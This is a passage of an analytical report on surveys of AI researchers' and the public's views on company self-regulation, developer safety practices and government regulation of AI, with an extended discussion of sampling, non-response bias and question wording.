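Agreement with a statement also shows little about how much people care. The UCL team asked respondents what one thing most worried them about AI, and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Three of these concern corporate power or motives:

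| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Control of AI by a few dominant actors | 3.9% |
| Development for profit over the public interest | 3.2% |
| The control and behaviour of big technology companies | 2.1% |

Together they come to 9.2%, and the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. So although a majority thought industry had too much say over research, fewer than one in ten mentioned a related concern when asked for their greatest worry. Malicious use came up more often than all three combined, at 10.6%. Researchers who worry mainly about criminals may see companies as allies, since companies can refuse to serve criminals, or may blame companies for making the tools available.

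Regulation was the main worry in 4.0% of answers, but that category combines people who feared too little regulation, too much, or the wrong kind, so the figure doesn't support either side of the debate. One respondent wrote of "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

Almost all respondents also agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. This does not necessarily show support for regulation, because a person who would rather have no regulators could still think that any who exist should consider everyone.

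### Researchers and the public on who should ensure safe use

UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the same survey, reports that AI researchers and the public hold different views on who is responsible for making sure AI is used safely. This is closer to the question of self-regulation than findings about confidence are, because it concerns who should have that responsibility, regardless of past performance.

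The UCL team took some of its questions, probably including this one, from a British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. In that survey, 41% of the public chose an independent regulator, the most common answer (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to choose the companies developing AI. NatCen, a British social research organisation, puts support for a regulator at 58% in 2024/25, so public support has grown if the question stayed the same. Some of the difference between the public's and researchers' answers may therefore come from comparing surveys taken at different times.

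Researchers and the public disagreed on a closely related question, so polls of the public can't reliably fill gaps in the evidence about researchers. For example, YouGov found that only 24% of Britons favored industry self-regulation, while 61% supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, but this doesn't show that researchers feel the same way.

In Pew's American survey, experts and the public gave similar answers about companies, with 55% of experts and 59% of the public lacking confidence in them. Both groups worried more about too little regulation than about too much. These results need not conflict with those of the other survey, which compared researchers around the world with Britons. Even apart from the difference in samples, experts and the public could agree that nobody is handling AI well and still disagree about who should handle it.

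### University and industry researchers

In the American survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. This 21-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, even though only about 210 respondents worked for private firms. Slightly more university experts doubted companies than doubted the government, whereas more industry experts doubted the government (48%) than doubted companies.

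The table sets this gap beside others from the same survey, the UCL survey and the 2022 survey of language researchers.

| Opinion | Universities | Industry | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence over the field (Michael and colleagues, 2022) | 82% | 58% | 24 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies (Pew, 2024) | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life (Pew, 2024) | 45% | 54% | 9 |
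| AI will have a positive impact on the United States (Pew, 2024) | 55% | 63% | 8 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 48% | 8 |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work (UCL, 2024) | 47% | 43% | 4 |
| AI designers take Black adults' views into account at least somewhat well (Pew, 2024) | 26% | 30% | 4 |

Both large gaps are about companies. Industry researchers were somewhat more optimistic about AI in general, but that gap was less than half the size of the gap in confidence in companies. The two groups hardly differed on several other subjects. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry were most worried about human extinction.

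Industry researchers' answers about training data don't fit the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that people have reasons to think well of companies when a company pays their salary. Requiring companies to get permission from every writer and artist whose work they use would cost them a great deal of money, yet 43% of industry researchers favored it. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between them and academics on this question. If industry researchers simply defended their employers' interests, they should have favored the rule less than academics did.

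Industry researchers may instead know something that academics do not. Some may have watched colleagues delay a product to fix a safety problem, for example. That evidence is mostly about one company, however, and the question was about American companies in general. Work may also have little effect on opinion, and researchers who distrust companies may simply stay at universities. Surveying the same people before and after they move between universities and companies would help separate these explanations. Industry researchers' confidence deserves extra weight if it comes from better information, but not if it comes from loyalty or self-selection.

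Among the industry experts, 39% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which is a high figure for people who worked for companies themselves. Frontier developers employ a small part of the industry, so few of these experts can have worked for one. The figure therefore does not measure what staff at Anthropic or Google think of their own employers.

The gap also affects the headline result, because two thirds of the American sample worked at universities and only about a fifth at companies. If the sample had been split evenly between the two, and each group had given the same answers, the share with little or no confidence in companies would have fallen from 55% to 49.5%, just short of a majority. The share with little or no confidence in the government would have stayed almost the same, at 52%.

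## Surveys on the safety practices developers should adopt

Researchers can strongly favor safety measures by companies without wanting to rely on companies. In a May 2024 survey, 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should immediately put safeguards in place against the risks of an unusual kind of AI system. Only 41% agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, but just 11% thought governments should never regulate them.

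Most surveys about safety practices don't ask whether respondents want companies to adopt these practices instead of binding rules or in addition to them.

### Safeguards and regulation for AI that might have experiences

The 2024 survey was about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that would perceive or feel things from their own point of view, as people and many animals do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 582 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal, and of 825 American adults who answered the same questions.

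Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, scored from −2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The means exclude "I don't know" answers. The table shortens the wording of the six statements about safeguards and regulation.

| Statement | Researchers' mean | Researchers who agreed | Researchers who disagreed | Public's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
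| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 | 68% | 20% | 1.43 |
| Developers should do so only once such systems exist or soon will | 0.16 | 50% | 39% | 0.61 |
| Developers should never do so | −1.17 | 11% | 77% | −1.36 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 | 41% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Governments should do so only once such systems exist or soon will | −0.10 | 38% | 43% | 0.01 |
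| Governments should never do so | −1.17 | 11% | 78% | −0.99 |

The researchers were split on regulating now, although the mean of −0.09 was close to zero. Only 15% were neutral. Slightly more agreed than disagreed, but the mean was slightly negative because 21% strongly disagreed, while 10% strongly agreed.

Researchers rejected permanent inaction by developers and by governments equally firmly, with a mean of −1.17 for each. They treated the two differently mainly on what should happen now, preferring immediate safeguards to immediate regulation by 0.88 points. The public had the same preference, by 0.62 points, but supported both.

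The 41% who wanted regulation now and the 38% who wanted it later may overlap, so it is risky to add them and conclude that 79% wanted it at some point. For the statements about developers, 68% agreed with "now" and 50% with "only once such systems exist", although the full wording of the later option includes "but not before". These figures add up to 118%, so if the people who saw each statement were alike, at least 18% would have agreed with both. Presumably many of them overlooked the word "only", and some respondents may have done the same with the statements about governments.

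All of these figures concern AI systems with subjective experience, which most of the researchers doubted existed. The researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues asked gave a median probability of 1% that such a system existed in 2024, and 25% for 2034. A researcher could therefore oppose a law on such systems as premature while wanting a law on the models that companies were already selling.

Prematurity can't be the whole explanation, because 68% of respondents wanted safeguards, which are just as premature when the system doesn't exist yet. Perhaps they thought a company could drop a mistaken safeguard quickly, while a mistaken law might last for years. They also had a low opinion of policymakers' expertise on this subject. In determining whether an AI system has subjective experience, 23% rated policymakers' views as very or extremely important, compared with 77% for those of technical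 AI experts. Researchers might be more willing to listen to governments about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which governments have dealt with for decades.

The statement about safeguards is also vague. Dreksler and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify the risks or who bears them. One respondent may have wanted to protect people from the AI, and another to protect the AI from suffering.

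### Practices that nearly all specialists supported

Two surveys of specialists asked about measures for advanced AI in general. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between April 26 and May 8, 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey's term "AGI labs" covered companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

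About half of the respondents (25) worked at these companies, 13 worked at universities, and 13 worked in civil society (think tanks and other non-profits). The team chose people it knew to have expertise in AI safety and governance, so the respondents were a small, invited group, not a sample of AI researchers. Those who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard.

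They rated 50 statements about what the labs should do, on the same scale from −2 to 2. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement. Seven practices reached 98%, which is 50 people out of 51:

- assessing a powerful model's risks before releasing it;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people;
- commissioning audits of models by third parties before release;
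- restricting who can use a powerful model and how;
- commissioning external "red teams", which attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- monitoring released systems and their uses;
- reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement. For example, it is hard to disagree with the statement that labs should establish "appropriate" restrictions. Two respondents could both strongly agree with it even if one wanted to block a few dangerous requests and the other wanted to keep the model from the public altogether.

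In the other survey, from 2024, 76 experts judged 27 measures against systemic risks from AI, meaning risks to society as a whole. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Three measures stood out, with more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 40% of the experts also included each in their preferred combination of measures.

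This was well short of unanimity, but the experts had to judge whether a measure would be technically feasible and effective against particular risks, which is a harder question than whether a lab should adopt it. Two of their three favorites, audits and risk assessments, are also among the seven measures that almost everyone supported in 2023.

### Which practices need outsiders or a law

The table sorts the seven practices from 2023 by who has to take part, and adds three less popular ones that involve a government. The numbers in brackets are mean agreement.

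| Who has to take part | Practices |
|---|---|
| The company alone | Risk assessment before release (1.9); tests for dangerous capabilities (1.9); restrictions on use (1.8); monitoring (1.7); review of research before publication (1.7) |
| The company and an outside auditor or tester | Third-party model audits (1.8); external red teams (1.8) |
| The company and a government body | Reports of accidents and near misses, which also go to other labs (1.7); registration of large training runs (1.1); notice before releasing a powerful model (0.9) |

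None of these practices strictly needs a law, since a company can choose to assess its own models, hire an auditor or tell a government about a training run. A law is needed to bind companies that would rather not follow a practice, or to give an auditor access that a company would refuse. None of the 50 statements covers whether there should be such a law. When respondents could suggest missing practices, one proposed that labs "should be subject to mandatory interpretability standards", meaning standards for how well people can understand the inner workings of a model. That sounds like a request for a law, but it was one of about fifty suggestions.

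The four layers of the White House accord all resemble practices in the 2023 survey. The experts gave internal audit teams a mean of 1.3 and board risk committees 1.4. They rated audits of models higher, at 1.8, than audits of a company's governance, at 1.3. The accord's auditor assesses the company's controls, which seems closer to a governance audit. A defender of the accord could still fairly say that experts recommended most of its contents three years earlier, though the same experts may think it inadequate because nobody can enforce it.

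Audits are the hardest practice to place in the argument about self-regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to confidential information. It lists as one advantage that society would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. On this view auditors do some of a regulator's work, but a company that can choose and dismiss its auditor is still largely regulating itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five large developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and numerical thresholds. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has a reason to look for such gaps, but anyone can check whether a published framework contains a threshold.

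The company employees in the 2023 survey were not hostile to safety practices. They agreed with the statements more than the academics did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16. The pattern was different for practices that involve a government or another company:

| Practice | Lab employees | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
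| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These differences are not statistically significant, and with only 13 academics, a few respondents could have produced them. But we would expect such differences if people inside the companies were more comfortable with "policing each other", in Trump's phrase, than with government oversight. A larger survey could test this.

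### Substitute or addition

The survey on subjective experience is the most informative here because it covered action by both companies and governments. Since 11% of researchers agreed that governments should never regulate, at most about 11% can have wanted company safeguards as a permanent substitute for regulation. At least 46% (68 + 78 − 100) wanted safeguards now and rejected the idea of never regulating, so for them safeguards were an addition to current or future regulation.

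Some researchers also supported company safeguards as a temporary substitute for government regulation. At least 27% (68 + 59 − 100) wanted safeguards now but did not agree that governments should regulate now. All these limits are approximate, because each researcher saw a random seven of 14 statements and only some saw both statements in a pair. The limits also apply only to this one kind of AI.

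The 2023 ratings do not show whether respondents wanted voluntary practices to supplement laws or replace them. An expert who strongly agrees that labs should commission audits may want a law requiring them, or may hope that voluntary audits will make a law unnecessary. Schuett and colleagues saw voluntary practices as a supplement. They hoped that labs would adopt the practices voluntarily, but they also described a path by which companies try out practices, the best ones spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators turn the standards into law. They did not ask respondents about this path.

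An updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, and that these policies informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Supporting a company's voluntary policy therefore need not mean opposing a law, since the policy may later inform one.

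The same paper gives an example of why a voluntary practice may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors. Pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities had a mean of 1.6 in the 2023 survey. Any lab can in principle pause alone, but the practice may need a law or an agreement among competitors to last.

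Schuett and colleagues held a workshop on May 5, 2023, for the people they had invited to the survey. Participants warned that labs might give up profits for safety only if other labs did too. The need for enforcement was a central theme. Participants suggested having third parties check whether labs followed best practices, and some wanted outside pressure on labs, such as binding regulation. The workshop is better evidence than the ratings that experts want regulation in addition to self-regulation, although only 21 people attended and the notes don't show how many held each view.

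More recent expert statements also favor combining company practices with outside pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless incentives and accountability make developers use them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results of the 2026 MIT study, whose panel included many people who do not publish on AI methods. In late 2025 the experts rated risks over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. They held both developers and governments responsible, and they ranked competition among developers and states as one of the most severe risks if current practices continue. This ranking is a reason to doubt that companies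 will voluntarily keep costly promises.

The experts' view that responsibility is shared doesn't fully show what they wanted from governments. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and allowing harm by failing to act. An expert could therefore rate a government as highly responsible because it ought to write binding rules for developers, or because only it can protect the power grid from an AI-assisted attack.

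## How sampling, non-response and wording affect these surveys

About 4% of the researchers invited to University College London's (UCL) 2024 survey gave answers that the team analysed. The other 96% may think differently, and an ordinary margin of error does not account for that because it assumes a random sample. Errors can also come from how the organisers choose whom to invite and how respondents interpret the questions.

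Some findings about self-regulation would hold even if errors of this kind were large. Only 3% of the professors in Axios' 2023 survey chose the private sector as the regulator of AI, and the true figure is very unlikely to be above half. A much smaller error could overturn the finding that a majority of American experts (55%) had little or no confidence in companies.

### Whom the organisers could invite

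No register of AI researchers exists, so each team builds its sampling frame from something easier to find, usually published papers.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five major AI conferences or in one major journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses from October 2023, which made the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time. It is useful here because the team documented its methods unusually well, although most of the questions asked for predictions about AI and none of the results concern who should regulate it.

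A frame like this leaves out people who publish elsewhere. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the frame omits FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. Researchers who study the harms of AI products may well trust companies less than their colleagues do. There are probably too few of them to change an overall percentage much, but a survey about self-regulation should include them.

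O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL sampled more broadly. They listed 165,226 people whose papers had appeared in four AI-related categories on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them. Such a list includes biologists who used an image classifier to count cells and sociologists who study chatbots. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and about 5% said it involved AI slightly or not at all.

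Axios' list of computer science professors covered more subjects but fewer career stages. None of these lists includes frontier developers' staff who don't publish, so the surveys can't show what those staff think of their employers' safety rules, however many people respond.

The choice of whom to invite can shape a survey's result even if everyone replies. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, polled the people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answers to similar questions about AI were 5% or 10%.

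One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the opinion of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the group was selected, which was reasonable for a meeting on this topic. The published results also included a warning that the sample leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously.

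The poll is a fair guide to what those 59 people thought. They also ranked advocacy and policy work among the fields that most needed extra resources, but this is very weak evidence that AI researchers want regulation, because people who doubt the danger had little chance of being invited.

### How many of them answered

The table gives the response rates for seven surveys relevant to researchers' views. The rates are not strictly comparable because the teams counted different things.

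| Survey and fieldwork | Sampling frame | People in the frame or invited | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 99,516 invited | 4,260 analysed | 4.3% |
| NLP Metasurvey, May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers in the field | 6,323 eligible | 327 completed | 5% |
| Pew, August–October 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences, living in the US | 8,377 listed | 1,013 completed | 12% |
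| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 answered something | 15% |
| Survey on trust in organisations, autumn 2019 | Authors at leading machine-learning conferences | Roughly 3,000 invited | 524 | 17% |
| Survey on practices for AGI labs, April–May 2023 | Specialists whom the team chose | 92 invited | 51 | 55% |
| Axios, July–August 2023 | Computer science professors | Unpublished | 213 | Unknown |

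O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which is correct but counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7,595 started and 5,318 (5.3%) finished. The team kept only the finished surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260. The published percentages are based on those 4,260 people, so the relevant response rate for judging them is 4.3%.

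The 5% for the language researchers is not a response rate in the usual sense, because Michael and colleagues did not invite everyone who was eligible. They advertised through a mailing list, on Twitter and in Slack channels, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to 568 senior authors. Some eligible researchers may have heard about the survey several times and others never. Open advertising also gives more weight to the organisers' own contacts than a random draw from a list would.

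### What the missing answers could hide

We can work out how wrong a survey could be without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited answer, and a share *s* of those agree with some statement. The people known to agree then make up *rs* of everyone invited. The true share of invited people who agree lies between *rs*, if none of those who did not answer agree, and *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

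In the UCL survey, 4.3% of those invited responded (*r* = 0.043), and two thirds of respondents (*s* = 0.67) agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their impacts. If none of the non-respondents agreed, the share of everyone invited who agreed would be 0.043 × 0.67, or about 3%. If all of them agreed, it would be 3% plus 96%, or about 99%.

The gap between the bounds is 1 − *r*, whatever the respondents say. If fewer than half the invited people answer a survey, this method therefore can't show that a majority of them holds any opinion, even if the respondents are unanimous. Only the 2023 survey of specialists can show a majority this way. Of its 51 respondents, 50 agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of their models, so at least 50 of the 92 invited people (54%) agreed. But this majority is only of those 92 people, whom the team had picked.

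Bounds like these separate what the answers establish from what a reader has to assume about everyone else. They don't forecast the true share. Nobody expects it to be 99%, for example, because that would require each of the roughly 95,000 researchers missing from the analysis to agree with a statement that a third of the respondents did not accept.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that pollsters should routinely publish a "total margin of error", which covers the possible effect of non-response as well as chance. They also extend the method to cases where the pollster knows something about the non-respondents. For example, if we knew that between 50% and 80% of the non-respondents in the UCL survey agreed with the statement, the true share would lie between 51% and 79%. This range is much more useful, but almost all of it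 comes from the assumption, because the respondents are such a small part of the total.

It is often more informative to ask how different the non-respondents would have to be to overturn a finding:

- For the UCL result to lose its majority, fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have to agree, at least 18 points below the respondents.
- Among the language researchers, 59% of those who took a side opposed government regulation of the systems they build. That majority disappears if opposition among the other eligible researchers was about 10 points lower.
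- Pew's 55% who lacked confidence in companies falls below half if the figure among non-respondents was only 6 points lower.
- Private-sector regulation would need the support of more than half of the professors who did not answer Axios, against 3% of those who did.

A 6-point gap between people who answer a survey about AI and people who don't is quite ordinary, but a 47-point gap would be very surprising.

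### When non-response causes a large error

Non-response distorts a percentage only if answering the survey goes together with holding the opinion. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has shown exactly how much. For a simple average such as a percentage, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the formula

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the share who agree in the sample minus the share who agree in the whole population. *f* is the share of the population that answers. *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no opinion, *σ* is largest when people are evenly divided, at 0.5. *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and agreeing with the statement. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

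The formula is an identity, so it holds however people decide whether to answer. The error equals the covariance between answering and agreeing, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answering is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), which becomes √((1 − *f*)/*f*) when divided by *f*. The formula assumes that people's recorded answers are their real opinions, so problems with wording are a separate source of error.

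With the UCL survey's *f* of 0.043, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 4.7. If the correlation is 0.05 and opinion is evenly divided, the error is 4.7 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 12 points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*, so a random sample of *f*/((1 − *f*)*ρ*²) people, here 18, would have the same typical error.

The table shows what different correlations would mean for a survey with this response rate, if half the population agreed with the statement.

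| Correlation | Share of those who agree who answer | Share of those who disagree who answer | Error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 2 points | About 450 people |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 12 points | 18 people |
| 0.21 | 8.6% | 0% | 50 points | 1 person |

The last row is the worst case again, in which only people who agree reply. The middle row is more troubling because it is quite plausible. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that 53 in every 1,000 people on one side answer, compared with 33 in every 1,000 on the other. An email about the responsibilities of AI developers might easily produce that difference by appealing more to people who worry about those developers. Or it might not, and the error might be 2 points or less.

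A large number of respondents does not make a sample representative. If the UCL respondents were a random sample, 4,260 answers would give a typical error of less than one percentage point. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the false confidence that comes from applying such small error estimates to large, unrepresentative samples. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues describe a case from the first half of 2021 in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. One of the surveys they examined had about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccination.

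Researchers can't estimate the correlation from the survey alone, because the data include only people who answered. After the 2016 US presidential election, Meng compared a large survey with the actual votes and found a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters. In a survey with UCL's response rate, a correlation of that size would cause an error of about one point. But Trump voters' reluctance to answer a political survey is a poor guide to what makes computer scientists answer one about AI, and there is no vote count to check AI researchers' views on self-regulation against.

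A higher response rate also protects less against bias than the formula might suggest. Suppose the population is evenly divided and people who agree are always 1.6 times as likely to answer as people who disagree. Then about 62% of respondents agree whether the response rate is 4% or 15%. As more people answer, the square root gets smaller, but the correlation gets larger and offsets it. More responses reduce the bias only if they come disproportionately from the kinds of people who were underrepresented.

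### Evidence about the people who did not answer

Several kinds of evidence can suggest that a large error is less likely, although none measures the opinions of people who did not respond. The AI Impacts survey has the most evidence of this kind.

When Grace (2024) announced the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that many AI researchers don't worry about the risks of AI and may not have opened the survey, and that their answers would have been different. The survey's design makes this less likely. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and the team offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so there was no large drop-out when questions about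 extinction appeared.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that if people with strong worries about AI had flooded the survey, removing them should change the result. Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about non-respondents, because respondents who have given the subject little thought may still differ from non-respondents who have given it equally little.

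Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This would matter for a question about self-regulation, because experts at companies have more confidence in companies. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents did. If distrust were 21 points lower among people in industry, as it was in Pew's question about confidence in companies, the survey would overstate distrust by about two points. That is worth correcting, but it would not turn an unfavorable result for self-regulation into a favorable one.

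Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. This fits a guess by Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to take part. Mitchell told Scientific American that people who get little email or are keen to have their voices heard were more likely to answer, and that they would tend to be junior. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, but whether it affects opinions about regulation is unknown.

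The survey of language researchers overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association. It underrepresented the Asia-Pacific region, which supplied 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Michael and colleagues suspect that their use of Twitter and personal networks was largely responsible. Even if researchers in the Asia-Pacific region were 20 points more favorable to government regulation than everyone else, correcting the imbalance alone would raise support from 41% to about 45%, still short of a majority.

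Comparisons of this kind only cover traits that someone can look up. Two professors of the same age, sex, country and citation count can still differ in whether they distrust Google, and that may decide which of them replies. A better test would be to offer a random group of non-respondents a lot more money, persuade most of them to answer, and see whether their opinions differ from those of the original respondents. AI Impacts mentions something similar as a possible improvement. In 2024 the team asked people why they had declined, and 12 out of tens of thousands replied. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

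### How wording changes the answers

Even a perfect sample can give a misleading percentage if the question is badly designed. The AI Impacts team tested the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups, so that only the wording could explain a systematic difference between the groups' answers.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half were asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance of this being possible, and the others were asked how likely it was to be possible after a fixed number of years. The researchers calculated a 50% chance within 17 years from the first group's answers and within 34 years from the second's. In another comparison, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, but did not give the same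 chance of all occupations being automatable until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Adding an example about bias in AI did not change how respondents answered when asked whether society should give more priority to AI safety research. Opinions about regulation may be steadier than forecasts, because people can answer from their own preferences instead of guessing about the future.

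#### Missing options

A single-choice question hides support for every option except the respondent's favorite, as Axios' question did. It can also leave out the option a respondent wants. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticises a question that made experts choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress by 2030. Experts who expected something outside all three had no accurate answer. Axios' list similarly had no option for supporters of co-regulation.

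#### Missing middles

The way a survey handles neutral answers can change its results a lot. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. If the team had left out the neutral answers, it would have reported 68% agreement (51 out of 75). If it had made the neutral respondents choose a side, agreement could have been anywhere from 51% to 76%.

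In their survey of language researchers, Michael and colleagues told respondents to pick a side even if their preference was slight, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of a view that should count as weak disagreement. Some of the 59% who opposed government regulation may have held that view. "59% oppose regulation" suggests much firmer opposition than that, though the forced choice does not make the figure wrong.

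#### Undefined terms

O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "artificial general intelligence" or "open source", and they warn that people's answers depend on what they took the terms to mean. "Regulation" is at least as vague. One person may think of a licence that companies need before training a model, and another of a label on AI-generated pictures, so their answers may not show whether they want the same laws.

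A long definition of co-regulation would make the question clearer but might lead respondents to favor whichever arrangement sounded most reasonable. A survey could avoid this by describing each arrangement in one neutral sentence, without using the word "regulation".

#### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. It could have inflated both the two-thirds share in the UCL survey who agreed that AI creators should be held responsible and the share who agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Some of the people who agreed with the second statement might also have agreed if it had said that industry's role is about right.

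Among the language researchers, the bias would have raised measured support for regulation, because the statement said that governments should regulate. If the bias had any effect, real support was probably below 41%.

The usual remedy for agreement bias is to include statements that point in opposite directions. The 2024 survey on AI with subjective experience did this, and 78% of researchers disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems. Agreement bias would have lowered that figure, so it can't explain why so many disagreed. A survey can also avoid the problem by asking respondents to choose between options. When AI Impacts asked which rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, 16% chose "much faster". In the UCL survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Agreement bias may explain part of the difference, though the two questions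 also differ in meaning and went to different people.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The UCL team and Grace have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey was wrong to treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and to ask them for a probability of human extinction. They argue that this approach reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

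Grace published the defence on October 31, 2025. The UCL team made these criticisms later, in a March 2026 paper that cites it. Grace was therefore answering critics in general, but did comment on the first UCL results, which the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation had published in March 2025. AI Impacts claims a response rate of 15%, compared with UCL's 4%. It also objects that the UCL team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not make clear how it had chosen the population, and had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

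The comparison of response rates is a little unfair. AI Impacts counted everyone who answered at least one question and excluded email addresses that did not work, while the 4% for UCL counts only analysed surveys and includes every address. Counting finished surveys and including every address for both gives 13.2% for AI Impacts (2,650 of 20,066) and 5.3% for UCL, so the AI Impacts rate is still about two and a half times as high.

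The 2026 paper addresses two of the other complaints. It describes the sampling frame in detail, and the consent rule probably accounts for the missing 20%. But it doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents, and says only that some self-selection is to be expected. Grace therefore has the stronger case on non-response.

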